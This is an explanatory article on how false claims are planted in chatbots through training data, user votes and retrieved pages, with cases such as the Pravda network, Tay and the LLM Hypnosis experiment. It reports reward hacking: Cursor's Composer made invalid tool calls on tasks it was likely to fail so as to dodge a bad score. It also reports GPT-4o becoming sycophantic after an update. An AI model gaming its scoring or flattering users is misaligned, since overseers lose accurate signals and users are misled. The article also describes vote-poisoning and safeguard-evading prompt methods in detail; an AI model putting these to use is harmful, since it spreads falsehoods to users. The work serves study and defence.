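# Planted fake news in the data chatbots learn from: how it gets in, and why it is hard to trace and remove

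## How a chatbot takes in new claims, and where a false one can be planted

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini writes its answers with a large language model, a program that gives a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. Companies train these models on enormous collections of text, mostly from the web, and many chatbots also search the web while they answer. Nearly anyone can publish on the web, and so can try to put a false claim where a chatbot will pick it up. Strictly speaking, data poisoning means deliberately placing false or harmful material in data that a model will learn from. Journalists also use the term for planting pages that a chatbot looks up and repeats without learning from them, which is a different mechanism and needs a different fix.

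There are three separate questions about any planted story: whether somebody published it for chatbots to find, whether it entered a model, and whether it changed what users read or believed. Evidence of publication is often good, while evidence of anything further is thin. Publishing in bulk so that language models will absorb or cite the material is called LLM grooming, and the best-known suspected case is the pro-Russian Pravda network. Anika Collier Navaroli, in Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (October 2026), describes a website for a fake American think tank that published more than half a million words in nine days, as about a hundred "reports" without bylines. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm built the site, and the Israeli government paid that firm nearly a million dollars through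 subcontracts. The word count and the payments are good evidence of what the think tank's backers wanted, but they don't show that any model took in the text.

### Text that ends up in the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. The model computes the probability of the next word, p(next word | earlier words; θ), where θ stands for all the weights. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeatedly adjusts θ to make the words that actually came next in a huge corpus more probable. Much of that corpus usually derives from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Pretraining produces a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly through instruction tuning, which means training on example requests with good responses. A company can later update an existing model through continual pretraining,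 which is further training on newly collected text.

Suppose someone invents a story that Anna Holt, a candidate for mayor of a mid-sized city, took a bribe from a waste contractor. To get the story into a model's weights, somebody has to publish it where a crawler will collect it, and the text then has to pass the company's filters, which discard spam and near-identical copies. If it passes, training makes the model slightly more likely to produce the words "Holt" and "bribe" together. The effect of a single page is usually small, but it may grow considerably if many pages tell the story in different words.

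Researchers describe the dose by the poison rate, the share of training data that is planted, but the figure means little unless you know what is being counted. The fake think tank's half a million words would make up one part in twenty million of a corpus of ten trillion words. But if the web holds 300 honest pages that mention Holt and a campaign adds 100 false ones, the poison rate among pages about Holt is a quarter. Among claims about the bribe it is 100 percent, because honest reporters don't write about a bribe that never happened. The bribe is a small data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little, so unreliable ones fill the search results.

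A model does not store a list of the pages it learned from, so a false claim in its weights comes without a source. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers do not usually share full details of their training corpora. An outsider who wants to know where the Holt story came from has to rely on data attribution, a family of methods that estimate which training documents caused a given output.

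### Ratings from users

Post-training usually also includes preference tuning, in which the model is trained on judgments about which of two answers is better. Companies pay people for many of these judgments, but some come from users who click a thumbs up or thumbs down. Like training on web pages, preference tuning changes the model's weights, in this case to make answers like the preferred ones more likely.

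The Holt story can enter a chatbot through user ratings if users get the chatbot to produce it and then rate the answer highly. They need only accounts, not a website or a search ranking, but they cannot see what happens to their ratings. Laboratories mostly don't disclose how heavily they rely on raw user ratings or how they screen them. The usual example of the risk in letting users shape a chatbot is Microsoft's Tay, which became abusive within a day of its public release in 2016.

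### Pages fetched while the chatbot answers

Retrieval does not change the model's weights, θ. As Sadeddine and colleagues describe it, the system finds web documents that match the user's question, appends them to the prompt, and has the model write its answer from them. In the notation above, these documents lengthen the "earlier words". If one of them contains the Holt story, the model can repeat it even if the story was not in its training data.

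OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release their models as named versions, each with a cutoff date for its training text. As far as is publicly known, a version's weights then stay fixed until the company releases another. These large public chatbots can appear to learn continuously, mostly because they retrieve new text, and partly because companies retrain them from time to time. Some products also keep notes about a user between conversations, but these are stored as text and are used only with that user. A new version doesn't necessarily have newer knowledge, since a company can apply new post-training to an old base model.

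| Route | Who can plant the Holt story | How soon it can appear | Who sees it | What has to change to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Anyone whose text a crawler collects and the filters keep | With the next model trained on that crawl, usually months | Anyone who asks that model about Holt, even with web search off | The weights; deleting the page protects only later models |
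| User ratings | Users whose ratings the company trains on | After the next round of tuning, perhaps weeks or months | Anyone who asks the newly tuned model about Holt | The weights again, after throwing out the bad ratings |
| Retrieval | Anyone whose page the search tool ranks highly enough | Within a day | Users whose question brings up the page | The page, its copies, or their place in the search results |

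The times for the two kinds of training are rough estimates, because companies do not publish their schedules. Developers can change the weights by retraining the model from scratch, which is very expensive, or by machine unlearning, a group of methods that try to remove the effect of chosen training data more cheaply.

### A hot dog contest and a case of rabies

The one-day figure comes from a journalist's test. In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, posted an article on his own low-traffic website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, he said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were presenting his ranking as fact. He had also invented some traffic police famous for hula-hooping.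 When his interviewer, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched for them during the conversation, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the ordinary results, named two of the invented officers and their cities.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a page naming herself champion of a later contest, in Paris, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. He guesses that his claim had more support by then, because the BBC had run his article about the stunt and several blogs had mentioned it. The stunt therefore tested the effect of a single page only at the beginning. A lone page can determine a chatbot's answer on a subject nobody else has written about, but it can fail to replace an earlier falsehood. If Germain is right, his BBC article strengthened the claim even while telling readers it was false, and other debunkings could do the same.

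The same weakness affected a much more famous person in June 2026, when Search Assist, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo, showed users the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story began as a running joke in a Reddit group devoted to feeding nonsense to AI models. In one post, Trump dies on June 7 after being bitten by Vice President JD Vance, who has himself died of rabies at the age of 205. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) gives the group's name as r/poison, but Reddit's statement in the same article calls it r/poisonai. The group started in January 2026 and had about 45,000 subscribers by the summer.

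The post was obviously not news, but a site called WKNA49 retold it in the flat tone of a news report. The retelling dropped the red crayon and turned a joke about Spider-Man into a sentence about "biological benefits", as a passage in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* shows. According to *Incident 1644* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, Search Assist cited the WKNA49 article alongside an unrelated report from ABC News.

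DuckDuckGo's Search Assist very probably took the story from live web pages, not from its models' training data, although AdNews wrote that the model had "absorbed" it. The evidence also shows how to tell the two routes apart. Search Assist cited live pages. DuckDuckGo says the feature scans the web for relevant content and writes a brief answer linked to one or two sources, so a single false page can be half of the evidence or all of it. The models also belong to other companies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, lists models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, several of which came out in 2025, before the Reddit group existed. DuckDuckGo said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and it fixed the result without retraining Anthropic's weights, which it had no way to do.

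A data void can exist for a specific question even when the person it concerns is widely covered, as Trump is. A screenshot of the false answer shows that the user had asked when Trump died of rabies, a question that only the hoax addressed. Similarly, a search for Anna Holt would bring up years of local reporting, but a search for Anna Holt's bribe would bring up whatever somebody had planted. The leading question doesn't fully explain the false answer, though, because AdNews reports that users who simply asked whether the president was dead also received it. None of the coverage identifies anyone who believed it.

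Reddit took no action against the group, saying its posts are clearly satire. That is a fair description, but it does little good once another site repeats the claims without the jokes. A short piece of text can also sway an answer. Koebler (2026), in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, reports a preprint by Hal Triedman and colleagues in which 13 words of retrieved text, on a site with user-written content such as Reddit or Wikipedia, were enough to make AI agents produce spam or scam content fairly consistently.

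It is sometimes unclear how a false claim reached a chatbot. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and planted it in blogs and in preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. As warnings, she gave the lead author a name that translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", stated in one passage that the whole paper was made up, and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements. Chatbots still came to suggest bixonimania, she recounts in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* (May 2026), though only after they had suggested likelier causes such as allergies and the user had mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen. A peer-reviewed article then cited the condition as real, which gave chatbots a more credible source for later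 answers.

Osmanovic Thunström built the test around the Common Crawl web archive, on the theory that whatever goes into the archive comes out of the models. She also acknowledged that chatbots now take in information live. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would have shown whether the chatbots learned the planted medical text in training or found it through live search, but she described no such comparison. Her result shows that the text reached users, but is weak evidence that any model learned it in training.

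Retrieval is in principle the easiest route to repair, since a company can block a page the same afternoon it notices the problem. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online and got misinformation back both before and after it published its own articles on them. A correction on the open web therefore does not reliably displace the falsehood, even when the chatbot could find it. Some planted claims cost people money in the meantime. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man and a partner took $1.3 million from dozens of women, and that Google's AI Overviews helped convince the victims he was an NFL player.

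### What a poisoner may be after

In everything described so far, someone is trying to get a particular claim repeated. Much of the research on data poisoning studies other goals, and its numbers don't apply well to planted claims.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a user's text contains a chosen trigger phrase. For example, an odd string of characters might make an otherwise normal model produce gibberish or faulty code. Other poisoning is meant to make a model useless on a subject, so that any question about Holt gets garbled text or a refusal. Planted news is a form of belief manipulation, which is poisoning meant to make a model prefer a chosen claim whenever the subject comes up, with no trigger.

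This difference matters most when estimating how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. A backdoor's trigger can be a phrase that occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so no other document counteracts the planted association. But a false claim about a well-covered politician is contradicted by every accurate page on the same point. So even if a few hundred documents are enough for a backdoor, they may not be enough to make a model say that a sitting president is dead. The number needed for the Holt bribe may be closer to that for a backdoor, because hardly anything in the corpus contradicts it, but this is a guess until someone tests claims of that kind.

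Experimenters also have to measure belief manipulation differently from other attacks. When an attack is meant to garble answers or plant a trigger, they can count the garbled answers or check whether the trigger works. With belief manipulation, a model may get the question wrong some of the time even before the poisoning, or give the false claim under one wording and the true one under another. Experimenters therefore have to compare how much more often the poisoned model prefers the false claim than an otherwise identical model without the poisoning.

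## Chatbots that learn from their users: Tay and a feedback attack

Microsoft released Tay on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and two messaging apps, and took it offline within a day. The chatbot wrote like a 19-year-old American girl. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Tay's engineers had trained it on anonymized public data and some material by professional comedians. They expected it to pick up more language from the people who talked to it. On launch day, one developer told BuzzFeed, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets" (quoted in Walker, 2016). In 16 hours Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets, some of which praised Hitler or wished feminists dead.

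### What Tay repeated and what it learned

Tay would repeat whatever a Twitter user wrote after the words "repeat after me". This explains many of its worst tweets more simply than the usual story that users taught the chatbot to be racist.

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the timing from tweets and from posts on 4chan, a message board known for organized trolling. Users there started a thread about Tay at 11:00 and provoked it more or less at random for almost six hours, without much effect. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the repeat command, and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan. The blog first claimed that the repeated phrases had entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations, but withdrew the claim after a search for examples found none. By this account, the tweets spread because trolls retweeted them and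 shared screenshots.

Tay also gave a few offensive replies without the command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum takes this as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. Exploring Possibility Space considers it an ordinary error by a program that stitches sentences together from a large body of text, and says it could have happened without any trolls.

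Another reply matters more for the history of planted falsehoods because it was a false statement of fact. Asked "Did the Holocaust happen?", Tay answered that it was made up. But Holocaust denial was easy to find on the web in 2016, and New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) criticizes Microsoft for describing Tay's training material only as "public data". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether users taught Tay that answer or Tay already had it at launch.

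Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" in a statement quoted in DW's *A racist machine*. Two days after the launch, it apologized on its blog and admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack", but did not mention the repeat command. On March 30, it accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and Tay promptly tweeted about drugs. Tay's successor, Zo, ran until 2019 and refused to discuss politics or religion.

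Exploring Possibility Space reprints a developer's comment describing a much smaller but clearer case of a bot learning abuse. The developer's chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after launch. The logs pointed to a single vitriolic user, and months later the bot still produced the occasional racist line. This is only an anonymous anecdote, but the developer had logs to check, which nobody outside Microsoft has for Tay. The Tay affair shows that strangers can make a chatbot embarrass its owner, but its only evidence that they can change what the chatbot tells other people is a strange sentence about Ricky Gervais and a few more like it.

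### How a vote can carry a fact

Tay was supposed to learn as it talked. Today's large chatbots learn from users' votes only later, through preference tuning. There were decent reasons to think this was safe, at least for facts. One user's votes should be far outnumbered by everyone else's, and users can't write the model's answers. Earlier research also suggested that preference tuning mostly affects tone, style and what a model refuses to do.

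Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions in *LLM Hypnosis* with an attacker who has an ordinary account and can only write prompts and vote. The attacker invents an animal called a wag, then asks the model to flip a coin and reply with one of two sentences, either that the wag lives in the jungles of Africa or that no such species exists. When the false sentence comes up, the attacker gives it a thumbs up.

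The attacker puts a false claim about an animal in a prompt, the model copies it into an answer, and the attacker gives that answer a thumbs up. A thumbs up holds only one bit of information, so the claim itself has to come from the prompt. If the company then trains on the prompt, the answer and the vote together, it is training on a false claim that has been rated as a good answer.

The training method in most of the experiments was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single votes and does not need pairs of competing answers. For a prompt x, an answer y and a vote f, which is +1 or −1, training tries to reduce the loss

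1 − σ( f · β · [ r − z₀ ] ), where r = log [ p(y | x; θ) / p(y | x; θ₀) ].

Here θ₀ is the model's weights before tuning and θ is its weights during tuning, so r measures how much more probable the answer has become. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β controls how far the model may drift from its original version, and z₀ measures how far it has drifted overall. After an upvote, training reduces the loss by raising r, which makes the answer more probable whether or not it is true.

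The coin flip matters because the attacker needs an answer that the model gives sometimes but not always. In a simplified picture, let p be the chance that the model gives the false sentence. The attacker can upvote it only in a share p of the attempts, and each upvote changes the model less as p approaches 1, roughly in proportion to 1 − p. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. Real models come fairly close to that. Qwen2.5, a model with seven billion weights, gave the attacker's sentence 47 percent of the time. Zephyr, which is the same size and was used for most of the results, gave it 68 percent of the time, sometimes with extra words around it.

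The same weights produce all of the model's answers, so a change learned from coin-flip prompts can also affect its answers to users who never ask for a coin flip. This effect was larger when the attacker added the plain question "What is a Wag?" to the end of the prompt, presumably because the training example then looked more like what an innocent user would type.

### What the planted votes changed

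In the basic experiment, Hilel and colleagues mixed 200 planted votes with 1,800 ordinary ones from a public collection of rated answers, and tuned the model on all 2,000. They tested it mostly on pairs of statements, checking whether it assigned a higher probability to the true or the false statement in each pair. The fake news consisted of four invented headlines, which claimed that Apple had cancelled production of the iPhone 17, the S&P 500 had dropped 9 percent in a day, the Federal Reserve had raised rates by 1.5 percentage points in an emergency meeting, and US unemployment had jumped to 10.4 percent.

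| What the attacker planted | Planted votes | Test | False or unsafe answer before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, by coin flip | 200 of 2,000 | Two statements | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animals, by coin flip plus the plain question | 200 of 2,000 | Two statements | 5% | 65% |
| Invented animals, with the attacker writing the training answers directly | 200 of 2,000 | Two statements | 5% | 97% |
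| Fake financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Two statements | 34% | 81% |
| Invented animals and fake news | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Open question | Not reported | Back to the model's old answers |
| Invented animals or fake news, preliminary run | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open question | Not reported | 16% |
| Insecure program code | 200 of 2,000 | Open request | Not reported | 60% |

In the two-statement tests, a result of 51 percent means that the model preferred the false statement on about half of the questions, as it would by guessing. That is still a big rise from 5 percent, but it doesn't show that the model now believes in wags. The fake news started from a higher base because a small model has little information about what the stock market did last week, and it already preferred the false headline about a third of the time.

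Ordinary votes gave surprisingly little protection. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, 1,000 planted votes pushed the false headlines to 85 percent when there were 2,000 ordinary votes and to 73 percent when there were 10,000. Hilel and colleagues conclude that the absolute number of planted votes matters more than their share. The likely reason is that the ordinary votes concerned unrelated subjects, so they did nothing to correct the false headlines. It is less certain how few planted votes are enough. The revised paper reports the same 73 percent for one planted vote per hundred ordinary ones, which would be only 100 planted votes, but I'd trust the first version's figure of 1,000.

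The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 of 5,000 votes planted, it went back to its old answers about the animals and the news. The false material got into open answers only in a preliminary run with half of 10,000 votes planted, and then into just 16 percent of them, as judged by another model, GPT-4o. The attack worked better for insecure code because Zephyr had already seen both the safe and the unsafe way to write it, and the votes only had to shift it toward the unsafe one.

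This gap matters for planted news because people rarely give a chatbot two statements and ask it to pick one. On this evidence, a few hundred votes would probably not make a chatbot mention the invented bribe in response to an open request like "Tell me about Anna Holt". The risk may be greater with "Did Anna Holt take a bribe?", which is closer to the two-statement test, but the experiments didn't cover questions of that kind.

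The training method also seems to matter. Hilel and colleagues repeated the animal test with Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that learns from pairs of answers, and reported 11 percent on the two-statement test and 5 percent on open questions. They call the effect comparable to the one under KTO, but it looks much weaker than KTO's 51 and 65 percent.

### Would it work on a commercial chatbot?

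Users' votes do affect the weights of commercial chatbots. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI found that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. It began restoring the previous version three days after finishing the rollout.

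These were honest votes from ordinary users, and they changed the chatbot's manner rather than its facts. Still, the episode casts doubt on pre-release checks. OpenAI's automated tests looked good and trial users liked the new model, though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. If those checks let through a change of tone that affected conversations on every subject, a false claim about one obscure person could easily get past them. General ability tests wouldn't help either, since the poisoned models in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments scored about as well as before on a short version of a standard knowledge exam.

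But OpenAI's process also differs from the experiment in a way that may protect it. Hilel and colleagues trained directly on the attacker's prompt, answer and vote. OpenAI says that during this stage it has the model write new answers to a prompt and scores them with several reward signals, including whether they are correct and whether users like them. If votes only help set the scores, the model has to mention the wag by itself before training can reward it, which is unlikely. The protection would be weaker if the attacker's coin-flip prompt ended up among the training prompts, because the model would then produce the false sentence about half the time. OpenAI doesn't say how it selects those prompts.

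The researchers also did not test any filtering. Two hundred conversations that all involve a coin flip about the same unknown animal would look odd, and a check for near-duplicates or a limit on votes per account might catch them with little effort. The experiment used small models and a few thousand votes, and Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate. The experiment is good evidence that votes can put a false claim into a model's weights, but it does not show how many votes this would take with ChatGPT.

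### What companies say they do with chats and votes

The three largest American providers all reserve the right to train on consumers' conversations, under somewhat different conditions. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Even after a user opts out, the entire conversation may be used for training if they rate a response thumbs up or thumbs down. This exception matters because the attack depends on the company keeping the prompt along with the vote. By default, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data.

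Since 2025, Anthropic may train Claude on consumer chats unless users opt out, whereas before they had to opt in (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user votes on a response, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback, which protects privacy but could make it harder to notice that one person cast two hundred votes, unless the company checks for that first.

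Google's notice for Gemini, as quoted by the policy-monitoring site ConductAtlas, has an exception similar to OpenAI's. When the activity setting is off, Google does not train on future chats "unless you choose to send Google feedback". These policies describe only what a company may do.

Most providers have months between releases to look for planted votes, but the coding company Cursor works much faster. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next one in 1.5 to 2 hours. Programmers vote implicitly, by accepting or rejecting suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75 and a rejected one scores -0.25, so showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent.

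In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor released new versions as often as every five hours, after training each one on billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from user interactions and running automated tests. Composer still learned ways to exploit the scoring. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

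That was an accident of the scoring, not an attack, and a system that learns from accepted code is an unlikely place to plant news about a mayor. Each user also contributes only a tiny share of the billions of tokens. But a company that updates its model every few hours has much less time to spot bad feedback than one that updates every few months, and must rely almost entirely on automated checks.

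### Memory in one account

The notes that some chatbots keep about a user can also contain falsehoods. If a user falsely tells ChatGPT that Anna Holt took a bribe, and ChatGPT saves this as a memory, it may bring up the bribe in that user's later conversations, perhaps for months, but not in anybody else's. Deleting the saved memory and any old chats that ChatGPT draws on fixes this.

Screenshots of a chatbot repeating a falsehood don't show whether a memory was involved. To rule that out, a tester has to ask the question without any memories and with web search off. In ChatGPT, a tester can exclude memories by using Temporary Chat. OpenAI says these chats neither use nor create memories, and that it does not train on them.

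However, what a chatbot stores in memory can later be used to train its weights. In March 2026 Google updated its Gemini privacy notice to say that it can use memories and chats imported from other companies' chatbots both to personalize answers and to train its models, according to ConductAtlas. A false note in one person's account could therefore become training text, though it would be one note among an enormous number of conversations and would have no upvotes.

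## The Pravda network and the dispute over what chatbots repeat

The Pravda network publishes between two and four million web pages a year on about 150 sites, with names such as News-Kiev.ru and NATO.News-Pravda.com. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first identified the network in February 2024. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) dates its launch to April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. TigerWeb's owner had earlier worked for a firm that built websites for the Russian-backed government there.

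The Pravda network's operators copy articles and Telegram posts from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, translate them in bulk, and republish them on sites that look independent of one another. They write almost nothing themselves. About 40 of the sites are in Russian and are named after Ukrainian cities and regions. Another 70 or so are aimed at Europeans, in languages that include Finnish and Irish. The older site Pravda.ru is a separate business.

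The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is an estimate by the American Sunlight Project (ASP), a US nonprofit that studies disinformation. According to NewsGuard, ASP found an average of 20,273 new articles every 48 hours on a sample of the sites and scaled that up to a year. ASP thinks the true number is higher because the sample left out some of the busiest sites, though in its press release it claims only "at least 3 million". According to Pulse Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group in London, put the 2024 output at about 6,000 articles a day, before a jump to as many as 23,000. At 6,000 a day, the total for 2024 would be about 2.2 million.

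Few people read the Pravda network's sites. One of the English-language sites had an average of 955 visitors a month, while the Russian state broadcaster RT had an estimated 14.4 million visits to its site. The American Sunlight Project (ASP) found 67 Telegram channels linked to the network, with an average of 43 followers each.

The number of false articles is harder to establish. NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability, has identified 207 false claims on the network. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes the 3.6 million articles as "spreading just 207 false claims", which can't be taken literally because the operators copy whatever their sources publish. Some of the 207 claims may have thousands of copies and others a handful, and calculating a poison rate for a particular claim would require knowing how many copies it has.

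### Who the pages are for

The Pravda network has published millions of articles but has almost no readers. ASP argued in February 2025 that this makes more sense if the intended audience is machines, since crawlers and search engines collect pages whether or not people read them. It concluded that the operators were probably trying to manipulate AI models, and called the tactic LLM grooming. A month later NewsGuard stated the intent as fact, writing that it had "confirmed" that the network was "deliberately infiltrating" the material chatbots retrieve. But NewsGuard had tested chatbots' answers, which can't show why someone in Crimea set up the websites.

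There are more ordinary explanations for a network that nobody reads. Its operators may be paid by the article, or they may be using its links to push other sites up the search rankings. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and millions of articles look impressive in a report to a funder. The timing also counts against ASP's theory. The network launched seven months before ChatGPT, so chatbots are unlikely to have been its original target, although they could have become its target later.

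The most direct testimony comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow who makes fake news for the Russian side. At a roundtable there in January 2025, he complained that AI models had all learned from Western media, and said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He was plainly stating his own intent, but NewsGuard shows only that the network republishes his stories, not that he runs it or speaks for it. Leaked Russian plans, discussed below with Armenia's election, bear more directly on the network's intent.

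Viginum found that the operators use search engine optimization (SEO), techniques for raising a page's place in search results. This finding is consistent with all of these explanations. But SEO does give the network a practical route into chatbots, because a chatbot that searches the web retrieves pages that rank well.

### One network, 33 percent and 5 percent

In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. It asked about each claim in three ways: as an "innocent" user who wanted the facts, with a "leading" question that assumed the claim was true, and as a "malign" user who tried to get the chatbot to write false text, sometimes with instructions for evading its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33 percent repeated the false claim, 48 percent refuted it and 18 percent did neither. When asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten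 chatbots accepted the premise, although Donald Trump's platform had never been available in Ukraine.

The audit supports a weaker claim than the headline that the Pravda network had "infected" Western AI. About 150 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to one of the network's articles, and some of those answers refuted the claim. So at least 95 of the false answers did not link to Pravda. Some of these came from two chatbots that never cite sources. In other cases, the chatbot may have found the claim in the Russian outlets that Pravda copies from, or accepted the question's premise.

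Alyukov and colleagues ran a test in April 2025, less than two months after NewsGuard published. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, running each chatbot four times in each city, for a total of 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, and three concerned broad falsehoods that major outlets had already debunked. Of the answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the falsehood and 34 (8 percent) cited the network.

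None of those 34 citations came from the 96 answers to the three broad prompts. Pravda was cited in 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 of the 160 answers about obscure stories. This is the main evidence that chatbots cite Pravda when they find few other sources. However, it rests on only three broad prompts, and repeating each one 32 times doesn't show how chatbots would answer other broad prompts.

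The products also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot, so close to a third of its 104 answers must have contained one. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 false answers. Only four answers in the whole audit used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Citing the network and repeating its claims were therefore largely separate failures, in different chatbots, and may have different explanations.

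A Pravda link can do harm even in an answer that refutes the claim. Of the 30 answers that cited the network without supporting its claim, only one told the user that the site was a source of disinformation. About a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

Differences in method may partly explain why NewsGuard got 33 percent and the university researchers 5. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard did not release its full prompts or coding rules, used obscure prompts designed to get past safeguards, and counted claims that a chatbot flagged together with claims that it repeated. NewsGuard does count an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim "only with a caveat urging caution". It defends the malign prompts by saying that real propagandists use chatbots that way. That use is reasonable to test, but a propagandist who asks for a false article and gets one has not been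 misled by Pravda. The two studies also tested different sets of chatbots, and companies may have fixed some answers after the publicity.

### NewsGuard's later audits

NewsGuard also regularly audits how often chatbots repeat false news claims from all sources. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts it at a little over 28 percent in January 2026. The rise looks worse than it was, because the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero over the same year, as The Decoder reports. That implies that correct refutations also rose, from about 51 to 65 percent. Both rates rose because chatbots with web search had stopped declining to answer.

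In July 2026 NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots on 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. They asked each chatbot one neutral and one leading question about each falsehood, for 180 answers in all, and left out the malign user. The chatbots refuted the claims about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had shelled, all six spotted the false premise. The easier test explains part of the rise from 48 to 75 percent.

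NPR passed an answer only if it opened by rejecting the falsehood, analysed it correctly and reached the right conclusion. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, but the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, and NPR counted the answer as a failure.

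Individual chatbots don't steadily improve. In May 2025, NewsGuard found that Claude gave false information in response to 3 of 45 prompts about Pravda claims, one of the better results. In a 2026 test, Claude did noticeably worse and treated the fake Le Point report as real. NPR found state-aligned sources more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones, which suggests that its searches were part of the problem.

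### Claims that almost nobody else covers

Two audits from the second half of 2026 chose their questions very differently. *GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, studied another Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, founded it in 2021, and both the US and the EU have sanctioned it. The "GEO" in the title stands for generative engine optimization, the marketing practice of getting content into AI answers.

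*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the Demos team took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote prompts about them in English, French and German. One claim was that Ukraine processes its dead soldiers into meat products, and GPT-4.1 Mini cited the foundation's own article as evidence for it. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that, of 3,000 answers from five models, 16.6 percent served the operation's purpose by endorsing a claim or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate. A further 30.9 percent discussed the subject without warning that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate, and about half rejected the claims.

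OpenAI objected that GPT-4.1 Mini was a retired model that only developers could use. Mistral similarly distinguished the raw model in the study from its consumer product. The results are therefore weaker evidence about consumer chatbots, but other companies build services on such models, often the cheaper ones.

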